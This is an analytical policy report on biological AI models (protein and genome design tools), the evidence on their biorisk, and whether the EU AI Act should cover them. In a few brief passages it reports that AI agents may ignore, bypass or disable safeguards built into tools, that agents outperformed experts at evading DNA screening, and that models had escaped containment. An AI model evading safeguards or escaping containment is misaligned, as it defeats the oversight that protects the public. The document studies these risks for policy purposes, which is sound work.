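How much hazardous knowledge a student model acquires should depend heavily on its training material. A student trained on 800,000 answers about maths and programming can learn little virology from them, regardless of the teacher's knowledge, but it keeps the knowledge already in its base model. A student trained on trillions of tokens of web text can learn dangerous facts from the text itself, even if the teacher would refuse to discuss them.

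Filtering the teacher's training data should offer some protection, since a teacher can't pass on details it never learned. The protection is incomplete unless the developer also filters the student's data. Google says it filtered the pre-training data for both generations of Gemma to reduce the risk of unsafe outputs. That aim is much broader than removing knowledge about weapons, and Google gives no figures for how much dangerous material the filters caught.

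Distillation is probably less reliable at passing on safeguards that developers add by training, such as refusing harmful requests. The student can learn to refuse if the developer includes the teacher's refusals among the examples, but it has no refusals to copy if the examples contain only solved maths problems. Mistral AI found that students scored better on benchmarks when the teacher had already been trained on human preferences. This suggests that some effects of that training carry over, but benchmark scores are weak evidence about refusals. Developers don't seem to rely on inheritance. Mistral AI also trained each student on human preferences, and Google used reinforcement learning to make its small models less harmful.

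Distillation doesn't transfer filters that run outside the model. A company that runs the student model itself can add them again, but once the student's weights are public, users decide whether to use filters.

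## How dangerous are the biological models left out?

Specialists rate a minority of biological models as serious concerns, and some models have designed proteins and simple viruses that work in the laboratory. But nobody seems to have measured how much any biological model would help someone who wanted to do harm. Estimates of the danger therefore depend largely on expert judgement.

### More attackers or worse attacks?

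Policy papers usually separate the same two dangers as Hopkins does. Language models may let more people attempt an attack, because they explain methods and help with problems in ordinary words. Biological models may raise the worst harm a skilled attacker could do, because they may find designs that an expert would miss. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, calls these lowering barriers to entry and raising the ceiling of harm. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from a British research centre, likewise argues that some biological tools could make deadlier attacks possible. ("Biological tools" is the usual term in this literature. It covers biological models as well as smaller programs for analysis and laboratory work.)

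The distinction is based on who can use each kind of model. To use a biological tool well, someone has to choose the right one for the problem, prepare the inputs, often write code, and interpret technical results. A novice would struggle with all of this. An expert already knows much of what a chatbot could explain, but can't compare thousands of possible proteins by hand.

If the distinction holds, the AI Act's systemic-risk duties cover the models that could increase the number of attempted biological attacks but miss the ones that could make an attack more harmful. Few people may be able to use the second kind to cause harm. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials needed to make a dangerous pathogen.

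The distinction is becoming less reliable because AI agents can now operate biological tools for their users. The Frontier Model Forum cites a RAND study from June 2026 in which agents built on language models could choose and run several such tools, at least for the initial steps. According to a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, the most immediate danger is that language models and open-source biological tools together lower barriers.

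Language models may also be starting to increase the maximum harm that someone could cause. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), reports that Anthropic's Claude designed new proteins on its own and that laboratory experiments confirmed that the proteins bound to their targets. If general models become good at designing proteins, the Act will cover more of the danger without any change to its definition. But the dedicated biological models will still exist, and anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it.

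### The Global Risk Index

The broadest assessment of these tools is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which Webster and colleagues published in September 2025 for RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. According to Zakaria's 2026 RAND Europe presentation, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, the team searched eight categories, including protein engineering, genome design, vaccine design and the prediction of a pathogen's properties, and found 1,131 tools (Chan and colleagues say 1,107). The team shortlisted 367 that might have frontier capabilities and assessed 57 of them in detail. It gave each of the 57 a single score based on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability.

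RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 of the 57 tools Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning they should be reviewed case by case. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Several of the Red tools can predict which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. Vaccine developers need the same predictions, and Chan and colleagues note that researchers used protein models this way during the Covid-19 pandemic.

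The 13 Red tools are 23% of the 57 assessed, but the team picked those 57 for their advanced capabilities and variety, so they don't represent biological tools in general. The Red tools are only about 1% of everything the search found, although the team did not assess most of the rest in detail.

The Index is also a judgement about what tools could do, and it doesn't seem to include tests of whether someone could misuse them. Zakaria recommends urgent evaluations and red-teaming (adversarial testing) for the priority tools, which suggests the team hadn't already done them. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static, which is a problem in a field where most of the 57 tools were less than 18 months old when the team studied them. RAND is now building an observatory to keep the ratings up to date.

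Outsiders can't easily check the ratings because, according to *AI enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a short project paper, the Index doesn't disclose which tools it rated. There are good security reasons not to publish a list of the most dangerous tools, but without one, nobody outside the project can say whether ESM3 or Evo 2 is among them. The Index also doesn't divide tools by training compute, so it doesn't show how many of the Red ones exceed the Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Many may fall below it, since Zakaria says developers can build many of these tools with modest compute. GovAI considers it an open question whether compute predicts their risk at all.

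### How many biological models have safeguards?

Very few biological AI models have safeguards against misuse. NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, puts the share at under 3%. Fattahi (2026), in a commentary on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gives a similar figure from that report, 3% of 375 tools, or about 11. The report itself says that most biological AI tools are open-weight.

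A low share is not alarming in itself, since a model that helps to design detergent enzymes may not need any safeguards. But the Global Risk Index suggests that developers don't restrict the most dangerous tools more than the harmless ones. As Chan and colleagues report, 47 of the 57 tools had at least one open-source component, and the Index found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and how accessible it was. Eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open-source, although with so few tools, one more open one would have changed that share by almost 8 percentage points.

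The Arc Institute and its partners left the genomes of viruses known to infect people out of Evo 2's training data. According to Chan and colleagues, another team later got round this exclusion with further training, although the resulting model had only a modest ability to recognise virus variants that escape immunity. The exclusion's effect before the further training is hard to judge, because there is no version of Evo 2 trained on the full data to compare it with.

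For the two larger ESM3 models, EvolutionaryScale relies on filtered API access instead. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes a more systematic version, in which a developer would set the level of access according to the tool's risk and the kind of access each user wants, while trying to keep access fair. An API lets the developer oversee how people use the tool. It can also widen access, because users don't need to run the model themselves.

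Gated access avoids the main weakness of data exclusion because users never receive the weights, so they can't freely retrain the model. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that AI agents may increasingly be able to reproduce some of a restricted tool's functions from published papers, open-source code and public datasets. It also cites experimental work suggesting that safeguards built into individual tools are unlikely to be enough, because agents may ignore, bypass or disable them.

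Developers of biological models also can't simply copy the safeguards used for chatbots. Zakaria points out that existing AI safety rules concentrate on content filters and training models to refuse harmful requests. A chatbot conversation often shows what the user wants, but a protein model's input is a partly blank chain of amino acids, which looks much the same whether the user is designing a medicine or a toxin.

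### What have AI-designed proteins and genomes done in the laboratory?

The best evidence that biological models can produce something new comes from laboratory tests of their designs. Chan and colleagues summarise many of them.

| Model | What it designed | Result in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| ProGen | Lysozymes, a family of enzymes that attack bacteria | Efficiency comparable to natural enzymes, with as little as 31% of the sequence in common |
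| AlphaProteo | Proteins that bind to seven chosen targets | Binding 3 to 300 times stronger than designs from earlier methods |
| EDEN | Antimicrobial peptides, which are short chains of amino acids | 97% showed activity |
| Evo | Proteins that block a bacterial defence system | Functional, with some unlike any known example |
| Evo and Evo 2 | Complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria | 16 viable viruses |

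The last result is the most important for biosecurity. Unlike a protein, which can work on its own, a virus needs a set of genes that work together. Two DNA language models produced genomes that met this requirement, and the resulting viruses contained substantial new sequence.

These viruses infect bacteria, not people, and their genomes are small. The researchers started from a well-studied natural virus. Later work by Black and colleagues, which Chan and colleagues cite, found that Evo 2's viable genomes were evolutionarily close to known ones. Other studies have found that Evo 2's sequences don't reproduce the large-scale organisation of natural genomes well, a weakness that would matter more for a larger, more complex organism.

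Chan and colleagues say that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with experiments to confirm that it works. They treat making an organism that can survive and making one with hazardous properties as separate achievements. A sequence isn't dangerous just because it is unlike anything in nature. To threaten people, a virus would need to do far more than copy itself, including spreading between people and overcoming the immune system.

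Novel sequences could still weaken one of the main defences. Companies that make DNA to order often screen it by comparing it with known hazardous sequences. Microsoft researchers found that AI-designed sequences could get past some of these tools, as Zakaria reports, and their work led to better detection methods. The Frontier Model Forum says that upgraded tools can now detect some redesigned sequences but will need continual updating. The Microsoft result is the clearest example so far of biological models making an existing safeguard less effective, although the sequences came from researchers testing the system, not from an attacker.

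### The sceptical case

Peppin and colleagues reviewed the evidence at the end of 2024 and concluded that the models then available posed no immediate biological risk. They looked separately at language models that provide information and biological tools that help design harmful agents. For each, they asked whether anyone had convincingly explained how AI leads to harm, and whether anyone had properly tested that explanation.

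They found both missing for biological tools. Most of the concern was based on what the tools might do in principle, and few studies had examined how they would fit into the whole process of making and releasing a pathogen. No one was known to have used one to cause real-world harm.

Their second argument is that the tools were not good enough. Even the structures predicted by AlphaFold, the best-known model for predicting protein structures, worked less well in the search for medicines than structures measured in experiments. AlphaFold learned patterns from data and could not account for conditions such as temperature or acidity. If a model's predictions are hard to use in drug development, where companies can test them openly and repeatedly, an attacker could not rely on them either.

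The third argument is that a design causes no harm until someone makes it, tests it and releases it, and these physical steps are difficult. Peppin and colleagues rate the barrier to creating a new pathogen as high, because it takes a well-resourced team with expertise in several technologies and extensive testing facilities. Much of the necessary skill is tacit, learned through practice and hard to pick up from instructions. Even with state support, researchers in the Soviet Union's weapons programme found it difficult to produce new strains.

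Scarce data may also slow the progress of biological models. Language models improved quickly partly because the internet supplied a huge amount of text to train on. Biological data is expensive to produce, and companies keep much of it private. Peppin and colleagues therefore expect biological tools to improve more slowly and less predictably than other kinds of AI.

Later work has weakened the argument about quality the most. The review came out before Evo 2 and before the AI-designed bacterial viruses, which showed that some models can produce working genomes despite their flaws. However, progress has not obviously accelerated since then. NTI's spring 2026 survey describes "steady, incremental progress" in biological tools over the preceding months.

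The physical argument has held up better, because nobody has published evidence that a biological model makes laboratory work easy. But it applies less to the people biological models are supposed to help. A state laboratory already has staff, equipment and materials. Chan and colleagues suggest that such groups may gain relatively less from AI because they start from a high level, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in their hands.

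Peppin and colleagues call it irresponsible to dismiss the possibility that AI could increase biological risk, and they don't use their findings to argue against all regulation. They recommend directing attention to models developed specifically for biology "rather than all general purpose AI models". This is almost the reverse of the AI Act's approach, so on this point the best-known sceptics agree with people who think the Act leaves out the wrong models. Some of the team work for Cohere and Mistral AI, which sell general-purpose models and would benefit if regulators focused on other models, but most come from universities and non-profits.

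### Does it matter if AI makes only some steps easier?

Qureshi and colleagues answer the sceptics with a model from Sandberg and Nelson (2020). It treats an attack as a chain of steps, all of which must succeed. If the steps are independent, the probability of success is the product of their individual probabilities:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

A tool can make an attack much more likely to succeed without helping at every step. Suppose an attack has seven steps and the attacker has a 50% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all seven is about 0.8%. If a tool raises the chance to 75% at only four of the steps, the overall chance rises to about 4%, five times as high.

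Suppose that one of the three steps the tool doesn't affect is a severe bottleneck, with a 1% chance of success instead of 50%. The tool still makes overall success five times as likely, but the probability only rises from about 0.02% to 0.08%. Sandberg and Nelson's reply shows that the bottleneck doesn't cancel the tool's effect, but not that the resulting risk is large. In reality, the steps are also not independent, because someone who lacks a laboratory is likely to fail at several of them.

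The number of potential attackers also matters. According to Qureshi and colleagues, Sandberg and Nelson assume a power-law distribution, with many more weak actors than powerful ones. If the chain becomes effectively shorter, the group that could complete it may grow quickly. This argument is about how many people could carry out an attack, so it applies better to language models, or agents that operate biological tools, than to a biological model that only experts can use.

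Peppin and colleagues ask researchers to study the whole chain, which is compatible with a biological tool adding to real-world risk by affecting only part of it. Qureshi and colleagues also slightly misstate this position, as a claim that a tool must affect the whole chain before it adds to that risk. The two teams disagree more about how much to conclude before those studies exist than about the logic.

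### Judging the analysis of ESM3

Qureshi and colleagues assessed ESM3 against a chain of seven steps in an attack, from intention through design, building and testing to release. For each step, they judged whether access to the model would make it easier, using three categories from British intelligence analysts' scale for uncertain judgements: "likely", "realistic possibility" and "unlikely". They concluded that ESM3 could help with the four steps they call design, learn, build and weaponisation.

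The case for design is fairly strong, because ESM3's developers built it to design proteins. The model could also plausibly help someone learn from failed experiments, by predicting why one version of a protein worked and another didn't. The ratings for building and weaponising an agent are much more speculative, because both steps are mostly physical work, which a better design makes easier only in some cases.

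The team says its ratings are subjective, based on ESM3's documentation and not validated with measurements. It also acknowledges that the chain combines getting materials, finding a laboratory and avoiding detection into one step. The sceptics think these are the hardest parts, so counting four steps out of seven may make ESM3's contribution look larger than it is.

They also concentrated on the small version of ESM3 that anyone can download, and argued that its core functions are the same as those of the larger versions. But they acknowledge that the larger versions should do better on harder tasks, and designing a dangerous protein would presumably be one of those tasks. Their analysis is useful as a list of abilities to test, but it is weak evidence that the downloadable ESM3 would help an attacker.

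### The trial of language models with novices

Researchers have studied language models much more rigorously. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five harmless tasks that together represented the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

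The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction from what most people had feared. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

The trial doesn't rule out a useful effect. The team expected success rates of about 40% with language models and 19% without, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On most of the intermediate steps, more people succeeded in the language-model group than in the other group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible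 range from 0.74 to 2.6.

The participants used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, in which novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also mention an argument that researchers have overstated the importance of tacit knowledge. Together, the laboratory and computer-based results suggest that AI has so far helped much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work.

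That supports part of the sceptical case, because a novice with an excellent design from a biological model would face the same difficulties in the lab. But Hong and colleagues did not give anyone a biological model, and they excluded people with relevant laboratory experience, so their trial provides no evidence about how much ESM3 or Evo 2 would help an expert.

### What has nobody measured?

No one seems to have published an equivalent trial for biological models, comparing skilled people who have such a model with equally skilled people who don't. The trial would need that comparison because biologists could improve proteins long before AI. Peppin and colleagues note that an early study of chatbots found potential for harm but didn't compare them with the internet. They add that later studies with this comparison found no statistically significant effect or, in one case, a minor one whose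 significance was unclear.

In 2026, evaluators mostly studied narrower questions, such as whether further training can undo Evo 2's data exclusion, whether agents can operate biological tools, and whether agents can beat experts at digital tasks. Chan and colleagues report that in one of these tests, ABC-Bench, every agent did better than the median expert at designing DNA fragments, evading screening and programming laboratory robots. Those agents ran on language models, so the results are better evidence about models the Act already covers than about the ones it leaves out.

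Combinations of agents and biological tools are also hard to assess from existing work. The Frontier Model Forum lists methods for evaluating them together as future work. It wants these tests to cover whether an agent can rebuild a restricted tool or restore something the tool's developer removed, which evaluating either one alone would miss.

There is also little basis for quantifying the overall risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports substantial uncertainty about how much AI adds to biological and chemical dangers, even for the general-purpose models that developers have tested most. The uncertainty is greater for biological models, and the AI Act does little to reduce it.

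## What would inclusion change, and how could it be done?

Classifying a biological model as general-purpose would mostly create paperwork for its provider. The duties to look for dangers and reduce them apply only to models with systemic-risk status, which the Act presumes at a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The largest ESM3 used about 11% of that and the largest Evo 2 about 22%, so neither would get the status automatically. To impose those duties, the Commission would have to find that such a model is general-purpose and then either designate it as posing systemic risk or lower the threshold.

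### What the label adds by itself

If the Commission classified the large ESM3 as general-purpose, EvolutionaryScale would have to document the model, including any safety tests it had already run, but wouldn't have to run new ones. A copyright policy would have little to cover, since natural proteins have no author. The databases that hold them can have legal protection, though. The training summary could be more useful if it showed whether the developer had used data on human viruses.

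The provider would also have no duty to watch what happened after release. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) point out in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, that providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk don't have to monitor their models on the market, report serious incidents, or even share information about incidents with the companies that build on their models.

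The open-source exemption also removes most of the documentation requirements. The European Commission's justification is that publishing a model's weights, architecture and instructions already makes the model transparent. To qualify, a licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model for free. A licence that bans commercial use or caps the number of users does not qualify. Charging businesses while letting academics use the model for free counts as monetisation, which rules out the exemption, but the provider may sell optional support or a premium version.

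Oddly, these conditions require less documentation from a developer that lets everyone do anything with its biological model than from one that restricts its model to academics. If Evo 2's licence grants all four rights without payment, its provider would have to produce only a copyright policy and a training summary. Qureshi and colleagues report that ESM3's code and weights come under a mixture of non-commercial and more permissive licences. Any version under a non-commercial licence would lose the exemption.

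The European Commission accepts open-source licences that forbid uses posing a significant risk to public safety, provided the restriction is proportionate and objective. It also allows providers to verify users before they download the model. But the licence must let those users pass the model on, so verification controls only who gets a copy directly from the provider.

Classifying a model as general-purpose would probably change more for the Commission than for the provider. Article 90, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, lets the Act's panel of independent experts issue an alert about any general-purpose model that "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level", even if the model doesn't have systemic-risk status. The Commission can then assess the matter using powers that include requesting information from the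 provider and evaluating the model. It has none of these powers over models that fall outside the general-purpose definition.

### Can a specialist model match "the most advanced models"?

To designate a model, the European Commission must conclude that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission expects this threshold to rise as models improve. If the comparison covers a model's abilities as a whole, a protein model will never meet it, and will fall further behind each time a better chatbot comes out, even though it is as dangerous as before.

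The Commission could instead compare abilities within one field. Annex XIII supports this by referring to a state of the art for each modality. General-purpose models have begun to design proteins, so evaluators could give them and specialised models such as ESM3 the same design problem. If ESM3 did better, the Commission could say ESM3 exceeded the most advanced models at a task that matters for biological risk.

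However, the best logo generator also outperforms every chatbot at its task. The Commission would need a reason to count protein design but not logo design. The Act's definition of systemic risk provides one, because it refers to serious effects on public health and security that can spread at scale. Qureshi and colleagues take roughly this approach by treating ESM3's ability to help with several steps of a biological attack as its high-impact capability. This is a sensible reading of the law's purpose, but a designation would need firmer evidence than their subjective ratings.

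A designation could also rest on "impact", which Annex XIII measures mainly by reach, such as the number of registered users. A protein model has few users compared with a chatbot, even if it could contribute to an epidemic and so has a large potential impact in the ordinary sense.

No single criterion in the annex is decisive. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, the Commission "shall take into account" the whole list, which leaves it considerable discretion. A court would probably accept that a specialist model can qualify in principle, but it would be harder to convince that Evo 2 qualifies now, because nobody has measured how much the model would help an attacker.

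Code models and distilled models are easier to designate. Most are already general-purpose, so the European Commission can skip the first step, and it can test them on the same benchmarks as the leading models. The Commission has also said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in a designation, and those criteria fit a coding agent much better than a DNA model. A small security model would still be hard to designate, because it may be very good at one dangerous task and mediocre at most others.

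The provider has to show that a model above 10^25 FLOP lacks high-impact capabilities, but the Commission has to make the case for designating a model below that threshold. A designated provider takes on the safety duties as soon as the Commission informs it of the decision. It must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give reasons that have arisen since the designation. Safeguards probably wouldn't be enough to reverse the decision, since the Commission rejects them as grounds for exempting models above the threshold. EvolutionaryScale could use ESM3's filters to help meet the safety duties but probably not to avoid them.

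### The scientific panel and the Commission's record so far

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) describes how the scientific panel issues alerts. The panel has 60 members, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026. A simple majority can approve an alert, which must give reasons and relevant facts. A third of the members can authorise a request for the Commission to demand information from a provider, though the AI Office may refuse.

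Both grounds for an alert require a general-purpose model, so the panel can't use an alert to bring Evo 2 within the definition. But its tasks include advising on how to classify models. If its members thought that breadth within biology was enough to make a model general-purpose, they could tell the AI Office, and their opinion would give the Commission some scientific support in court.

As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have announced any designation or alert, or taken a position on a named biological model. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that on 23 November the panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Until then, the panel's most visible contribution had been suggesting questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment.

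In October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that officials were reviewing the replies to the Commission's August information requests and hadn't named the companies involved. The developer of a specialised model may therefore have received a request, but no public information suggests that one did.

### Four ways to bring biological models in

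| Route | Who decides? | How long might it take? | How secure is it in court? | What could it achieve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify one model, then designate it | Commission | Months | Weak, because the provider can contest both steps | Safety duties for that model |
| Revise the Guidelines | Commission | A few months | Uncertain, because a court may read the definition differently | Basic duties for a class of models |
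| Adopt a delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Several months to a year | Fairly secure for a general threshold, less so for a biological one | Safety duties for models that are already general-purpose |
| Amend the Act | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | Eight months to several years | Strong | Safety duties whether or not a model is general-purpose |

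The Commission could classify models as general-purpose one at a time, using the exception in paragraph 20, without changing any text. Qureshi and colleagues consider this the easiest short-term remedy for ESM3. But the Commission would have to explain why it was departing from its own criterion, and EvolutionaryScale would have a strong reason to sue.

Hopkins prefers general guidance because she worries that separate decisions would treat similar models differently, and that models nobody brought to the AI Office's attention would stay unregulated. That is a good argument for using guidance on the first barrier, but guidance can't remove the second. If the Commission declared all large biological models general-purpose, their providers would have to produce summaries and documentation, but nobody would have to test a model for dangerous abilities until the Commission designated it individually.

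**New Guidelines.** The Commission can revise the Guidelines without anyone else's approval. It took less than three months to go from consultation to adoption with the first version. Qureshi and colleagues suggest three possible changes to Section 2.1: dropping the language requirement, adding an exception to it, or adding a test for models that perform a wide range of distinct tasks within one field.

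If the Commission dropped the requirement, every model above 10^23 FLOP would be general-purpose by default, including the chess and weather models it now excludes, and their providers would have to rely on the exception for narrow models. Waiving the requirement only for models of biological sequences would be simpler, but the Commission would have to explain why it did so for proteins and not for music. It couldn't justify this by saying that proteins are more dangerous, because danger isn't part of the definition.

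A test of generality within a field would be more principled. The Commission could list tasks in biology, set a standard of competence for each, and require a model to meet that standard on a minimum number of them without further training. To be consistent, it would have to apply similar tests in other fields. Some music generators and weather models might then pass, and their providers would take on duties that do not improve biosecurity.

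A **delegated act** lets the Commission change specified details of a law unless Parliament or the Council objects. According to what appears to be the Commission's FAQ, reposted by ITM (2025), changes to the AI Act generally require legislation, but the Commission may alter the systemic-risk threshold. It can also add benchmarks and indicators. It can't change the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63), so a delegated act alone would not extend the rules for those models to a biological model that falls outside the definition.

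A delegated act could still be useful alongside new Guidelines. Once the Guidelines had recognised large biological models as general-purpose, the Commission could use it to set a lower systemic-risk threshold for them. Providers of models above that threshold would then have to notify the Commission and prove that their models lacked high-impact capabilities, so the Commission would no longer need to make the case against each one. However, a court might not accept a separate threshold for one kind of data, because the Act gives the Commission this power to keep thresholds in line with the state of the art. The reference in Annex XIII to thresholds for each modality would help the Commission's case.

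Which models are covered would depend heavily on the threshold chosen. A threshold a thousand times lower, the ratio used in the 2023 US executive order, would be 10^22 FLOP. It would clearly cover the large versions of ESM3 and Evo 2, but the downloadable ESM3 might or might not be covered. Lowering the threshold for all models enough to cover Evo 2 would be much worse, because it would also impose the safety duties on many ordinary chatbots.

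Qureshi and colleagues propose amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, whether or not it is general-purpose. They call this robust but slow. The original Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption, although the Digital Omnibus took about eight months.

Changing Article 51 alone wouldn't be enough, because the definitions of systemic risk and high-impact capabilities, the safety duties and the rules on alerts also refer to general-purpose models. Lawmakers would have to adjust all of these provisions and replace the comparison to "the most advanced models" with a criterion that makes sense for biology, such as the ability to design a working virus that infects people. This would take more work than a single amendment, but it would make the legal test depend directly on whether a model is dangerous.

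### What would the safety duties require of a biological model's provider?

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a technical report from October 2026, argues that the Act and the Code of Practice leave providers of models with systemic risk considerable discretion over biological risk. Providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so the AI Office can't easily compare their results. They concentrate on the standard public version of a model and pay less consistent attention to special arrangements, such as access for trusted researchers. The AI Office also has little information about how providers respond to worrying results.

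GovAI makes nine recommendations and treats five as priorities. It wrote them for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, but they also give a fair idea of what the provider of a designated biological model might have to do. The table applies them to one model offered through an API and another with public weights.

| GovAI's priority | Biological model behind an API | Biological model with public weights |
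|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the risks of trusted access | Test what approved users could do with fewer filters | Of little use, since everyone has full access |
| Monitor use after release, and escalate and report incidents | Look for suspicious requests in the provider's records | Rely on reports from outside |
| Report how well safeguards resist misuse | Test whether users can get round the filters | Test whether further training restores abilities the developer removed |
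| Link capability thresholds to named responses | Restrict access if a test shows a dangerous ability | Decide before release whether to publish the weights |
| Report the help a model gives in a standard format | Compare experts with and without the model | The same |

The last priority would be the hardest to meet and possibly the most valuable. Chatbot developers can already build on some trials with novices, but the provider of a biological model would have to design a trial with experts almost from scratch. Most estimates of the danger now depend on how much such a model helps experts, and the trial would begin to provide evidence on that. If it showed that a model gave experts little help, the provider could use the results to ask for a reassessment.

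GovAI also says that some of its recommendations depend on the AI Office issuing new guidance or revising the Code. Providers of biological models would need such guidance even more, because tests written for chatbots usually can't be run on a model that accepts only DNA. Designating Evo 2 before the guidance existed would require its provider to run state-of-the-art evaluations when almost none exist for biological models.

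### Would it be too late once the weights are public?

The European Commission would probably designate an open-weight model too late to prevent its release, because the Act exempts models before release. The Commission can ask a provider to recall a model, but a recall wouldn't delete the copies people had already made. The duty to protect the model from theft would also be pointless once anyone could download it.

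A compute threshold works earlier than individual designation because a provider that expects to exceed it can complete its risk assessment before deciding whether to publish the model. A lower threshold for biological models would therefore be much more useful for preventing the release of a dangerous open-weight model than the power to designate such models individually.

Designation could still affect what the provider did next, because the Commission's lifecycle rule would extend the safety duties to the provider's later versions of the same model. A successor trained from scratch would need its own designation. A risk assessment might also help companies that screen DNA orders prepare for the sequences a model could produce.

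Even after a designation, the non-profit behind Evo 2 might avoid these duties by arguing that its release wasn't commercial. EvolutionaryScale couldn't make that argument. Inclusion would therefore work best for a model whose developer already controls access and worst for one that nobody can withdraw.

### The case against inclusion

Some of the burden would fall on academic science. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four kinds of responsibility that a systemic-risk provider must assign under the Code: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A large AI company can give these jobs to separate teams. A university laboratory may have only one professor and a few doctoral students, so the person who built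 the model might also have to carry out the assurance review, which would then be worth little. The Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it has to show compliance in another way and may get more requests for information.

Hopkins replies that only the most powerful models would face the strictest requirements, and that the research exemption protects academic work. Most laboratories would notice little difference, since few can train a model with 10^23 FLOP. But if the exemption covers a university's public release, the university avoids paying for safety work and the public goes without the protection that work would provide. If the exemption doesn't cover the release, the university has to pay for the work or keep the model private.

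Some developers outside the EU might respond by forbidding use on the EU market in their licences. European scientists who respect the licence would then lose a tool that an attacker could still download. This is a serious drawback for open-weight models. It's less of a concern for large commercial models, because their developers want to keep European drug companies as customers.

Critics can also object that inclusion would reduce legal certainty. Developers can easily check compute and modality, whereas a laboratory might argue for months about whether protein folding and inverse folding are distinct tasks. The present rules aren't certain either, but developers can at least predict what the Commission will do under them. New Guidelines could preserve much of that predictability by naming a few models that count as general-purpose and a few that don't.

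The AI Office may also lack the capacity. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI argues that regulators should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. An open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) warns that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. If the AI Office can't yet verify what OpenAI says about a chatbot, adding protein models would stretch its capacity further.

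The AI Office does have some outside help with biology. SecureBio (2026), which develops biological threat evaluations, announced in February that it belonged to a consortium working for the Office on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. GovAI and SaferAI are also members. The consortium will monitor how AI might expand access to such threats, which sounds closer to the danger from chatbots than to that of experts designing something worse. However, the number of biological models needing close attention may be manageable, since the Global Risk Index rated only 13 tools Red.

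Compute thresholds would also cause problems. Meyers and colleagues expect them to become a poor guide to risk as distillation, fine-tuning and smaller specialised models improve, and want the AI Office to reconsider them. Amazon and Microsoft, which provide general-purpose models, were among the project's supporters, but the criticism applies especially well to biology. Many of the tools rated Red may be too small to reach even a lower threshold, while a large model trained on harmless plant genomes would exceed it.

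The objection to stretching the definition is harder to answer. If a protein-design model counts as general because proteins have many uses, it is hard to say which models would count as specialised. In a 2024 GovAI analysis of how to manage the risks of biological tools, John Halstead wrote that they "will likely require a distinct policy response". Supporters of inclusion can reply that the Act's wording is open and that waiting for a new law leaves the gap in place. That is a reasonable argument for an interim measure if evaluators find a model that is clearly dangerous. Without such a model, the Commission would weaken its legal credibility by adopting a broad reading whose immediate result would be to make developers of protein models write a copyright policy.

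## Which other rules reach the models left out?

No EU law in force seems to require the developer of a biological model outside the general-purpose category to test it for dangerous abilities. Other rules apply later, when someone builds the model into a regulated product, exports it to a weapons programme or orders DNA designed with it. In December 2025 the Commission proposed the European Biotech Act, under which DNA suppliers would have to check their customers and a group of experts would monitor biological models. The proposal contains no duties specifically for the models' developers.

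### High-risk uses under the AI Act

The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to two groups of AI systems. The first is AI in products that EU safety law regulates and an outside body has to check, such as many medical devices. The second is AI for the uses listed in Annex III, which fall in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Neither group covers designing proteins or genomes.

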